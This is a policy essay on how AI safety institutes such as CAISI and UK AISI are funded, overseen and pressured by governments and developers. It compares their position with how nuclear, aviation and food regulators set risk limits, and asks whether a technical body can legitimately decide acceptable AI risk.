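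Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* confirms, citing the news agency UPI, that the department temporarily restricted exports, but it links the restrictions to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It doesn't discuss how much the tests mattered, so the account of their role depends on Transformer's reconstruction of private meetings. If that reconstruction is right, the government blocked and then unblocked a model without comparing it with any threshold, so Anthropic could not have known which capability to reduce, and better testing by CAISI would not have changed the outcome.

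### CAISI since July

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was still running the centre as well.

The White House has taken more direct control of CAISI. In October, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. A White House official attributed the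 move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

AP, citing two former officials, described the new arrangement as informal. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a risk report he has commissioned from his science and technology council.

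Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads that force. Its stated purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). In late November, DiMolfetta reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026) that Clayton would also run the national cyber director's office until the Senate confirms a permanent head. If that job includes supervising CAISI, one of CAISI's two overseers now also leads the force charged with keeping America ahead in superintelligence.

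The move could give CAISI more influence, which it lacked over Mythos. Some people told AP that being nearer the president might also bring the centre more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Both effects are possible, and outsiders can't tell which is stronger while the findings stay unpublished. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that decisions of such public consequence need a public explanation.

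### UK AISI's ties to ministers

UK AISI is close to its government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Transformer presents these links as a strength and says UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI, partly because it contributes to the work of regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

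Leung's two posts illustrate the trade-off, since she is responsible for UK AISI's tests and also advises the prime minister. A prime minister who can ask her what a test result means is less likely to misunderstand it. But an adviser to the prime minister also hears about trade deals, investment and relations with Washington. If she helped to write a capability threshold, outsiders could not be sure that those concerns had not affected it. There is no public evidence that they have influenced UK AISI's work, and the risk would exist for anyone who held both posts.

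The developers' own documents give some reason for confidence in UK AISI's independence. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. This is an imperfect comparison of the two institutes, because the developers chose what to list and CAISI may have reported flaws in classified settings. The documents do show that UK AISI has reported unwelcome findings and that developers have published them.

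UK AISI also depends on a foreign government, as the Trump administration showed when it blocked testing abroad. Britain will find it hard to apply a threshold to American models whenever the White House objects to the tests.

### Dependence on developers

The institutes rely on developers for models, technical help and many of their recruits. Araujo and colleagues describe the relationship with industry as close and productive, but note the criticism that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. Even honest testers have a reason to avoid embarrassing a company if they need its invitation to examine its next model.

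Suppose an institute is choosing between capability thresholds of 14% and 22%, and the evidence supports either. It knows that one large developer's next model will probably fall between them. If that developer can end its testing agreement, the institute may reasonably fear that it will lose all access to the developer's later models if it chooses 14%. It could choose 22% to keep that access and sincerely believe that this makes the public safer.

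The administration hasn't released the detailed terms of CAISI's agreements with developers, and the published descriptions contain little about developers' rights. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a developer may refuse a particular test, comment on a report before publication or prevent its release.

CAISI's official role adds to the ambiguity. NIST calls it "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. *CAISI Letter* (2026), published in June by the office of Republican Senator Ted Budd, praises the centre as a trusted resource for America's leading AI companies. Developers' trust is useful to a testing service and may be why they share models with weakened safeguards, but they would probably trust a body less if it could fail those models.

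OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company might do this because the tests find flaws it wants to fix, or because it prefers a friendly federal tester to stricter state laws. Whatever the motive, CAISI is in an uncomfortable position when a company it tests lobbies for its budget.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promote independent evaluation firms as an alternative to government testing, but, as AP points out, the companies can limit the firms' access and stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what role government testing plays if companies build internal evaluation teams or hire outsiders. One answer is that government testers don't depend on company fees, although this advantage is weakened because they still need the company's permission to test.

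Staff also move between developers and the institutes. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Kratsios wants to encourage more of this, and told a House committee in July that the centre should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Experts in testing can earn far more in the private sector, so short stints may be the only way to attract some of them.

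An institute employee who expects to return to a developer in two years may hesitate to recommend a threshold that would delay its products. Staff who used to work for a developer may also share their old colleagues' view of which risks are serious, or be too hard on a rival. A ban on recruiting from industry would remove these problems, but the institutes would lose much of their expertise. It seems better to bar recent employees from decisions about their former company and make them wait before they rejoin a company whose models they tested. The FRONTIER Act would require private verifiers to be independent of the industry, and it would be odd to hold the government's own testers to a lower standard.

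As director, Burns would have supervised tests of his former employer, Anthropic, and its competitors, so he had a real conflict of interest. Recusal would also have been a fairer response to any sincere concern about this. The administration could have had someone else oversee the tests of Anthropic's models.

### Money and staff

Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets differ because they use different figures for CAISI. AP puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, counting only the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years.

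| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular annual funding | $10 million, unchanged for three fiscal years | About $80 million, implied by AP's ratio |
| Funding for 2026, including the loan | About $15 million | Just under $90 million, implied by Transformer's ratio |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical specialists |

The two ratios imply similar British budgets, so the gap is well established even though the exact figure isn't.

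A small budget can influence which threshold an institute recommends, even without outside pressure, because stricter limits can cost more to test. In the five-stage example, the looser limit needed about 60 trials per stage and the stricter one about 340. At an illustrative $5,000 per trial, testing one model would cost $1.5 million under the looser limit and $8.5 million under the stricter one. Testing under the stricter limit would use up most of CAISI's regular funding but only about a tenth of UK AISI's. CAISI staff drafting a threshold would therefore have a practical reason to recommend the looser limit, and might describe it as the only realistic choice.

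H.R. 9363, the bill that would put CAISI into law, provides $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because, according to FedScoop, nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Two people familiar with the committee's talks gave Transformer another reason: a procedural rule keeps such bills within a spending ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which is $20 million for CAISI.

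More money would pay for more trials and a wider choice of staff, but it wouldn't protect the centre from whoever provides it, and a larger budget gives politicians more to threaten. Fees from developers, which the June discussion draft would have allowed, would reduce CAISI's reliance on Congress but increase its reliance on the industry. A compulsory levy on every large developer, whatever its results, would be safer than a fee for each test, because no company could reduce the institute's income by refusing tests.

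### Promoting growth and testing risks

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, exists to create the conditions for economic growth. Two sources told Transformer that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI elsewhere because this mission could conflict with testing for danger.

The centre has conflicting instructions. When Lutnick renamed it in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in AI while keeping models secure. The U.S. Department of Commerce also expects it to work with another part of NIST to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The centre might therefore regard a strict threshold as a success in one of its tasks but a failure in another.

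The tension would probably affect how the centre handles uncertainty. If it wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer loses sales and complains to the commerce secretary within days. If it clears a dangerous one, the harm may come years later or not at all, and nobody may trace it to the test. Officials in a department that promotes business will hear much more about false alarms, so they may gradually demand stronger evidence before calling a model dangerous, even if the written threshold stays the same.

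Growth and safety don't always conflict. A company that wants to sell software to banks or hospitals benefits if a respected institute finds the software's flaws first. A disaster could also damage the whole industry. But these arguments are strongest for faults that customers would notice, such as weak cybersecurity. Few customers will pay more for a model because it is less likely to help a terrorist attack other people.

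UK AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government and has no particular duty to promote the technology industry. This should reduce the conflict of interest, though it could return if a prime minister wants investment from AI companies.

### What the proposed remedies would change

An institute established by law is harder to close or redirect. According to Transformer, a statute would insulate CAISI from political influence and help it attract better staff, who would have less reason to fear losing their jobs. H.R. 9363 would also have given Fall a formal place in any interagency process over Mythos. Under the bill, an administration could still replace the director, and testing and publication would remain voluntary.

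Giving directors a fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, would deal with the most direct form of pressure on them. It might not have protected Burns, because the Commerce Department could argue that he had not yet taken office. American courts might also reject such protection, as the Supreme Court did in 2020 for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, although that official had far more power than the director of a testing centre. A fixed term would not address pressure over access or money, and a director nearing the end of a term may be looking for a job at a developer.

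A duty to publish would make most kinds of interference easier to detect. AP compares AI testing with the work of the American road safety agency, which crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. An AI institute could not be as open, but it could publish each model's result, the threshold it applied and any change in its assumptions, such as a tenfold cut in the estimated number of attacks. Exceptions for secrecy would weaken this duty, because an administration could classify anything that embarrassed it. To limit this, legislators with security clearance could receive the full report at the same time as the minister.

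Publishing test results works badly with voluntary access, because a company that expects an unflattering report can decline the test. Compulsory access removes that option and lets the institute choose a strict threshold without fearing that companies will stop submitting models. The European Commission can already compel access. The institute would still need engineers at the company to cooperate, and it would depend on politicians as much as before. If a minister decides when to use the power, the minister can spare a favoured company or harass one that has fallen out with the government, as Anthropic had.

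Moving the institute out of its current parent body would help most with the conflict over growth, but how much it helped would depend on where the institute went. H.R. 9363 would have the commerce secretary study two options, and the institute would still report to the secretary under both. Some legislators have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Department of Energy has national-security expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War buys AI models and had a dispute with Anthropic, so its tests of Anthropic's models would have had little credibility. An agency outside every department would avoid these conflicts, though the president and Congress would still control its leadership or funding.

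The last remedy is to have one body write a threshold and another test models against it. The tester then couldn't relax the threshold when a powerful developer's model fails, or choose one because it is easy to test. The writer wouldn't have to bargain with developers for access. The tester would still have some discretion over how to run and mark the tests, and the writer would need the tester's data to revise a threshold.

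Having one body set thresholds and another apply them does little to protect independence if one person supervises both. NIST's standards staff could write a capability threshold for CAISI to apply, but the commerce secretary could pressure either one. The separation would be stronger if Congress chose the risk threshold, a regulator outside the Commerce Department turned it into a capability threshold, and CAISI sent its test results to both. An official who wanted to help a particular developer would then have to influence institutions with different leaders, at least one of which would have seen the original results.

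## How nuclear, aviation and food regulators divide the work

In older dangerous industries, the government usually decides how much risk is too much, and companies have to show that they stay within the limit. This is the main finding of *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations (the think tank now called CFG). They chose nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, which can all harm the public and have well-developed safety systems. They compared each industry's rules in the United States and two other jurisdictions with AI developers' policies as of October 2024. They found the reverse in AI, where developers chose the limits.

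The finding describes these industries accurately, but the comparison can't show that government limits made them safe, because Behrens and Özcan picked only mature systems. Some of the regulators also don't rely on a fixed number. Drug regulators weigh each medicine's benefits against its risks, much as verifiers would weigh an AI model's under the FRONTIER Act. But a patient who takes on a drug's risks also gets its benefits, while the victim of an AI-assisted attack may not benefit from the model.

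"The government" could also mean an inspector, a panel of scientists or a commission of political appointees. Which of them chose the risk threshold matters when deciding what an AI institute should do.

### Britain's nuclear limits

In the 1980s, a public inquiry under Sir Frank Layfield examined plans for the Sizewell B nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Layfield concluded in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

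In 1979 the Health and Safety Executive first published its Safety Assessment Principles, the technical criteria nuclear inspectors used to judge reactor designs. It did not explain to the public how much risk was tolerable until nine years later. AI developers have likewise published capability thresholds before saying what risk they accept.

The 1992 edition gives four levels for a person's yearly risk of death.

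| Yearly risk | What it applies to | HSE's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | The most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept in any British industry |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public's risk from a new nuclear power station | A level that new stations could broadly achieve |
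| 1 in a million | "Broadly acceptable" | Roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home |

HSE based the limit for workers on death rates in other industries. Fishermen, divers and helicopter pilots were exceptions who ran higher risks. For the public, HSE wrote that "it seems clear" the limit should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that the result happened to match the risk from traffic. HSE didn't derive the factor of ten, which is a value judgement.

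British law requires the operator of a plant that meets the limit to keep reducing risks until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The regulator stops asking for improvements only when the risk is below the "broadly acceptable" level. AI thresholds could work the same way. In the earlier example of a five-stage biological attack, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year corresponded to novices passing each stage about 14% of the time. A second limit a hundred times stricter would correspond to about 5.5%. A developer whose model fell between the two could release it, but would have to keep adding safeguards until they became disproportionately expensive. This would discourage developers from treating the threshold as an allowance to use up.

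Only 24 organisations and individuals had commented in the formal consultation on the first edition by July 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. A second public inquiry, into plans for a station at Hinkley Point, had more effect. Michael Barnes, the barrister who conducted it, wanted to limit the public's risk to 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the upper limit for industry in general. It rejected his proposed limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers, because the average depends on which workers the operator counts.

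HSE chose these numbers itself, but it concluded that Parliament and the public, not the regulator, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

Operators do most of the testing. They calculate the risks from their plant and set out the evidence in a safety case, which inspectors check before granting a licence. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a newer reactor design, compares the reactor's calculated risks with the official targets. In 1992, inspectors also had to approve the restart of each reactor after its periodic shutdown.

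The law gave HSE some protection from interference. A separate commission, whose members included representatives of employers and workers, oversaw HSE but could not tell it how to decide a particular licence. A minister could still issue a direction in a specific case. CAISI has no equivalent protection from the commerce secretary.

### America's nuclear goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress left regulators to define the phrase. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, officials licensed reactors for years without directly asking how safe was safe enough. They made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection. In 1973, regulatory staff suggested a limit of one serious accident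 per million years of reactor operation, although nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's standing committee of expert advisers urged it to adopt numerical goals, and sent it a draft in October 1980. The NRC history calls the choice of limits a predominantly social and political task, and the draft contained obvious value judgements. It gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 separate deaths. The committee also suggested plants spend up to $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and $5 million to prevent an early death.

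The NRC then held two workshops with industry, academics and public interest groups, and published a proposal for comment in 1982. It tested a revised version for two years, during which staff compared past decisions with the goals but could not use the goals in licensing. The commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, adopted the final goals in August 1986. They left out the extra weight for large accidents and the spending guidelines.

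Both numerical goals use a figure of 0.1%. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%.

About 200,000 of 340 million Americans now die in accidents each year, or 1 in 1,700. The first goal is a thousandth of that risk, or about 1 in 1.7 million a year. Cancer kills roughly 620,000 Americans a year, or 1 in 550, so the second goal is about 1 in 550,000 a year.

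These goals change as other risks to people rise or fall. In 1986, accidents killed about 95,000 of 240 million Americans, which made the first goal 1 in 2.5 million. Read literally, that goal now permits about 50% more risk, largely because many more people die from accidental drug overdoses. Without the roughly 75,000 overdose deaths, it would be about 1 in 2.7 million. Hardly anyone would consider overdoses a reason to accept more dangerous reactors, and a government that defined an AI threshold as a share of existing risk would have to watch for the same effect.

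Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 is the most risk that anyone should have to bear, and operators must normally do much better. The first American number is 170 times lower, but as a goal it is closer in purpose to Britain's "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million.

The goals also have less legal force than Behrens and Özcan suggest when they describe American limits on reactor failure as requirements. The 1986 policy statement influenced later regulatory decisions, but an NRC staff paper confirms that it was not a regulation. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to use numerical goals as licensing standards. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough and whether to require improvements to existing plants.

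### Finding a measure that matches the goal

The NRC's staff needed a measure that was easier to estimate than deaths, so they chose the chance of serious damage to the reactor core, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. This benchmark is roughly equivalent to a capability threshold for an AI model.

A second substitute failed. The 1986 statement proposed that the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material should be below 1 in a million a year, but didn't define "large". In 1990 the commissioners thought this limit was within a factor of ten of their health goals. After further analysis, staff concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the goals, and the commissioners let them stop work on it. The mismatch took seven years to discover, in an industry with far better models of accidents than AI has.

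Estimates of the risk of core damage can also change greatly when they are recalculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two. If a regulator had used the first estimates to decide which plant could operate, it would have relied on a difference that came mostly from the calculations.

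The NRC has recently given companies a larger role in choosing risk measures. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes a voluntary licensing route, approved in March, under which applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives. This moves nuclear licensing closer to AI, where developers write their own safety frameworks, but a reactor company still needs a licence. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a wider, 553-page proposal.

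### One in a billion flight-hours

American aviation rules require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". The well-known figure of one in a billion flight-hours comes from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on how to comply, not from the rule itself. A manufacturer may in principle propose another way to show that its aircraft is safe.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to European work on automatic landing and Concorde in the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers started from the accident rate at the time, about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight-hours.

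Treating the accident record as good enough was a value judgement, and the 100 was a convenient round number. Engineers and regulators made these choices with little involvement from passengers. The figure of once in a billion hours applies to each type of failure, not to an aircraft's overall risk of catastrophe.

Nobody can confirm the figure by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take over 300 years to reach a billion hours. Manufacturers instead estimate how often individual parts fail and calculate how likely a system and its backups are to fail together. They also have to show that no single failure would be catastrophic.

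The calculation doesn't work if the backups tend to fail for the same reason, just as the five-stage example doesn't work if people who pass one stage are likely to pass the next. In 1992, the Health and Safety Executive warned that software can have this problem. In experiments, designers who worked separately on the same task sometimes made similar mistakes. Two AI safeguards trained on similar data might have the same weakness.

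Manufacturers do most of the tests and analysis, and the FAA lets some of their employees carry out checks on its behalf. The danger of relying on companies became clear after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Behrens and Özcan recount that Boeing had not told regulators or pilots critical facts about MCAS, an automated flight-control system that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had also underestimated the severity of an unwanted activation of the system, classifying it as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion standard did not apply.

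### Who decides on food safety

The European Union separates the science from the decision more formally. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks and publishes its opinions. The European Commission and the member states decide what companies may sell, and can also consider economic, social and ethical factors. The EU created EFSA in 2002, after the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis damaged public trust in official scientific advice.

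In 2023, EFSA reported no critical areas of concern with the weedkiller glyphosate, though it identified some gaps in the data. The member states did not reach the required majority for or against renewing its approval, and the Commission then renewed it for ten years. Opponents of the renewal could blame the Commission without accusing EFSA's scientists of making a political choice.

The idea of separating risk assessment from decisions about how to respond owes much to a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which is unrelated to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The council divided risk assessment into four steps, in which scientists identify a hazard, work out how the harm changes with the dose, estimate people's exposure, and combine the results into an estimate of risk. Officials then decide what to do about the risk.

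The council wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct, but it advised against putting them in separate organisations. Scientists who lose touch with decision-makers may do careful work on questions that don't matter to the decision. International food bodies adopted the distinction in the 1990s, and the EU went further by putting the two tasks in separate organisations, which the council had advised against.

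Critics such as Erik Millstone, a British scholar of science policy, argue that the separation is never clean. Officials influence an assessment by deciding what to ask, and scientists make value judgements when they decide how cautious to be. For example, to set a safe daily intake for a chemical, scientists usually take the highest dose that caused no harm in animal tests and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for differences between animals and people, and another for differences among people.

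If 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did no harm to the animals, the daily limit would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams for a person weighing 70 kilograms. A margin of 1,000 would reduce that to 3.5 milligrams. Biology gives some guidance on the right margin but doesn't determine it, so part of the decision about acceptable danger takes place inside the assessment. (This is a practical case of the inductive risk that Rudner and Douglas described.)

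The National Research Council later accepted part of this criticism. In 1996 it recommended that officials and affected groups help decide what scientists should study, from the start of an assessment. Even so, an imperfect separation between scientists and officials is better than none. Because the margin of 100 is a published convention, outsiders can dispute it and see when scientists depart from it. An AI institute could similarly publish a standard safety margin for its tests and explain any exceptions.

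The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) mostly reviews studies that companies have paid for. Since 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, which makes it harder to hide unfavourable ones. AI developers could be required to register their dangerous-capability tests in the same way, so that a verifier would know which results to ask for.

### The four systems compared

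| | British nuclear power | American nuclear power | Aviation | EU food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the number | HSE, at the request of a public inquiry | A committee of expert advisers | Engineers and regulators | EFSA, for limits such as safe daily intakes |
| Who adopted it | HSE | Commissioners appointed by the president | Aviation authorities | The Commission and member states, when they set legal limits |
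| Public process | Two inquiries and a consultation | Workshops, public comment and a two-year trial | Mostly technical consultation | Some consultation, then votes by member states |
| Who tests | Operators, with checks by inspectors | Operators, with checks by the NRC | Manufacturers, with checks by regulators | Companies supply studies and EFSA reviews them |
| Legal form | Guidance that inspectors apply through licences | Policy statement | Guidance on a binding rule | Binding limits on what companies may sell |

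### What carries over to AI

In three of the four systems, the law is vague and the numerical threshold is in guidance or a policy statement. "Adequate protection" is no more precise than the FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", but the AI bill has no later step in which an accountable official must publish a number and defend it. The numbers in the older systems also matter because companies need a licence or certificate, which AI developers don't.

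A government could decide now how much extra risk from AI is too much, even with little data on AI accidents. HSE and the NRC did not need a long record of reactor disasters to set their limits. HSE looked at the risks that workers and travellers already ran, and the NRC looked at accidents and cancer.

An AI safety institute would have much more trouble than a nuclear or aviation regulator in checking whether a risk limit had been met. Nuclear and aviation engineers can measure how often a valve or sensor fails and use the results to estimate the chance of a larger accident. Testers of AI models have few comparable measurements and no settled way to combine them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a milder version of this problem, and it adopted numerical goals but kept them out of individual licensing decisions. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI.

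The NRC's 1983 policy excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its safety goals because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". The NRC promised instead to do everything necessary to keep those risks very low. Many of the proposed AI thresholds concern terrorists and criminals, so they would cover the kind of risk the NRC thought it could not measure. The nuclear goals are therefore a better precedent for accidents with AI agents than for biological weapons.

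The nuclear numbers also depend on geography. An inspector can identify the people who live within a mile of a reactor, but an attack made possible by an AI model might harm anyone in the world. A limit on AI would therefore have to cover society as a whole, and Britain found such a limit difficult to set even for reactors. The first edition of HSE's document suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992, HSE had decided that it could not say how many reactors this allowed, because competing companies might propose new stations and the government would have to decide on them one at a time. HSE instead used a limit for each plant, which lets the total risk grow with the number of plants. Separate limits for AI developers would likewise let the total risk grow with the number of developers.

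None of the older systems has a close equivalent of a national AI institute. In all four, companies produce most of the evidence and a public body checks it, whereas UK AISI and CAISI run their own tests but can't require anyone to prove that a model is safe. Moving the burden of proof to developers would save the institutes a lot of routine work, so they could concentrate on checking suspicious results and on tests that need secret information. They would still need enough staff to repeat important tests, since a regulator that only reads a company's paperwork can miss problems, as the FAA did at Boeing.

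A regulator could also use an institute's results and still make its own decision. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes a similar arrangement. Companies can now reuse safety data from reactor projects with the Department of Energy or the Pentagon when they apply for a commercial licence, but the NRC still does its own review. Some commenters objected that military and civilian projects use different risk thresholds and that secrecy could prevent proper scrutiny. Both objections would apply to CAISI's classified tests, and the confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 would be a further obstacle.

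## Whether a technical body can legitimately set an acceptable level of risk

If a legislature gave a national institute the power to set a risk threshold and protected it from influence by ministers and developers, the institute's unelected staff would decide how many expected deaths the public should accept in return for AI's benefits. (Expected deaths are the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by its probability.) Even if the staff chose well, that would not show that they had the right to make the decision.

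In the earlier example of a biological attack, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on attacks that kill 1,000 people allows one expected death every ten years. The stricter limit, 1 in 10 billion, allows one every 10 million years. Suppose that only the looser limit would let hospitals use a model that saves 50 lives a year through earlier diagnosis. The model would save 500 people for each expected death, which is a strong argument for the looser limit. But the victims of an attack would mostly not be the patients whom the model had saved, and some of them might have preferred the stricter limit. An institute can estimate the lives saved and the expected deaths, but it is harder to see what entitles it to tell the people at risk that the exchange is fair.

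### Participation, results and procedure

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguishes two kinds of argument for accepting a government's decisions. Input-oriented arguments are that citizens took part in the decision or elected the people who made it. Output-oriented arguments are that the decision solves the problem. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput", or procedural legitimacy, which a decision has if the people who made it worked efficiently and openly, consulted the public and can be held to account. Both scholars were writing about the European Union, but their categories are also useful for AI institutes.

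Participation matters least when an institute only advises, because voters can remove the minister who decides. It matters more when the institute drafts a threshold, and a vote in the legislature provides it only if legislators know they are voting on a number and roughly what that number means. Certification is the hardest case because no legislature votes on individual models. A certifier's democratic authority therefore comes entirely from the law that created its role, even if that law is vague about acceptable risk.

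Good results would help to justify all three roles. An adviser would give accurate estimates, a drafter would write thresholds that prevent disasters at a reasonable cost, and a certifier would stop the right models. But nobody can observe most of these results in time. If the true risk of an attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the looser limit, the chance of no attack in the first decade would still be 99%. At the limit itself, the chance would be 99.9%, so the public could learn almost nothing from a decade without an attack about whether the institute had done its job.

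The remaining possible source of legitimacy is procedure. An institute can publish its assumptions if it advises, answer objections if it drafts thresholds, and give reasons and allow appeals if it certifies. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, consider good procedure indispensable where results are uncertain in the short term, as they are for the institutes. They also warn against relying on it alone. Good procedure can't make up for poor results or little participation, although scholars often assume that good results can make up for little participation, and vice versa. An institute could run a flawless consultation on a risk threshold and still be unable to say who authorised it to choose one.

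A decision needs more legitimacy when the stakes are higher. Scharpf calls legitimacy "relational" because people need much stronger arguments to accept a decision that affects their vital interests or deepest convictions. Few would question an institute's right to decide how to score a hacking test, but it needs a stronger claim to authority to decide what probability of a mass killing is acceptable, even if the same staff do both jobs.

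### The arguments for delegation

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, developed the best-known argument for independent agencies in the 1990s. He held that politicians struggle to make credible long-term commitments because they may want to break them before the next election, and that an unelected agency can keep those commitments for them.

This argument applies well to risk thresholds. A government that relaxed the limit on the annual chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would raise the chance of one during a five-year term from 0.05% to 0.5%. In return, it might get a large investment from a developer within months. A minister who thought mainly about re-election would take the deal, and the next minister could face the same offer.

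Central banks are the usual example of this sort of delegation, but the British version supports only part of the case. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet the target. A risk threshold is more like the target, and a capability threshold is more like the interest rate. A government could therefore protect capability thresholds from short-term politics without giving up its choice of risk threshold. (The European Central Bank defines its own inflation target, so democracies do sometimes delegate both.)

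Majone limited his argument for independent agencies to policies that make society as a whole better off. He thought elected politicians should decide who gains and who loses. Setting a risk threshold involves both kinds of decision. Everyone benefits from avoiding a disaster, but a looser limit benefits developers and their customers while it exposes people who may never use the model to more risk.

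Expertise is another reason to delegate, though knowing how long a safeguard takes to build doesn't settle whether the extra safety is worth the wait. A legislator may see little difference between a risk of 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, while an institute's staff could explain that building the safeguards for the stricter limit would delay a model by six months. Once they have explained this, the legislator can also weigh the delay against the extra safety.

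Institute staff also don't profit when a company releases a model, which makes them better candidates than developers to set the threshold. They are less independent than they may appear, though, because the institutes recruit from developers and need their cooperation. The lack of a financial stake is a weaker reason to prefer an institute to a legislature, since legislators don't usually profit from a release either, although they may want donations from developers or jobs in their districts.

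### The arguments against, and some replies

A risk threshold allows some danger to people who haven't agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues note that in some fields a risk may be acceptable because the people affected have consented. That justification can apply to a patient who agrees to an operation, but not to the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, because nobody can ask everyone who might die in one.

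Defenders of delegation can correctly reply that legislatures don't get everyone's consent either, and that keeping a model off the market also harms people who never agreed to that, such as the 50 patients a year in the example. However, an election gives the people affected some influence over the decision and a way to reverse it, which hiring good scientists doesn't.

A total of expected deaths also leaves out who dies. According to Koessler and colleagues, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for especially vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. If an AI threshold counted only the total, a threat to a children's hospital would count no more than any other threat to the same number of people. Whether some people deserve extra protection is a question of fairness, and an expert in testing models has no special skill in answering it.

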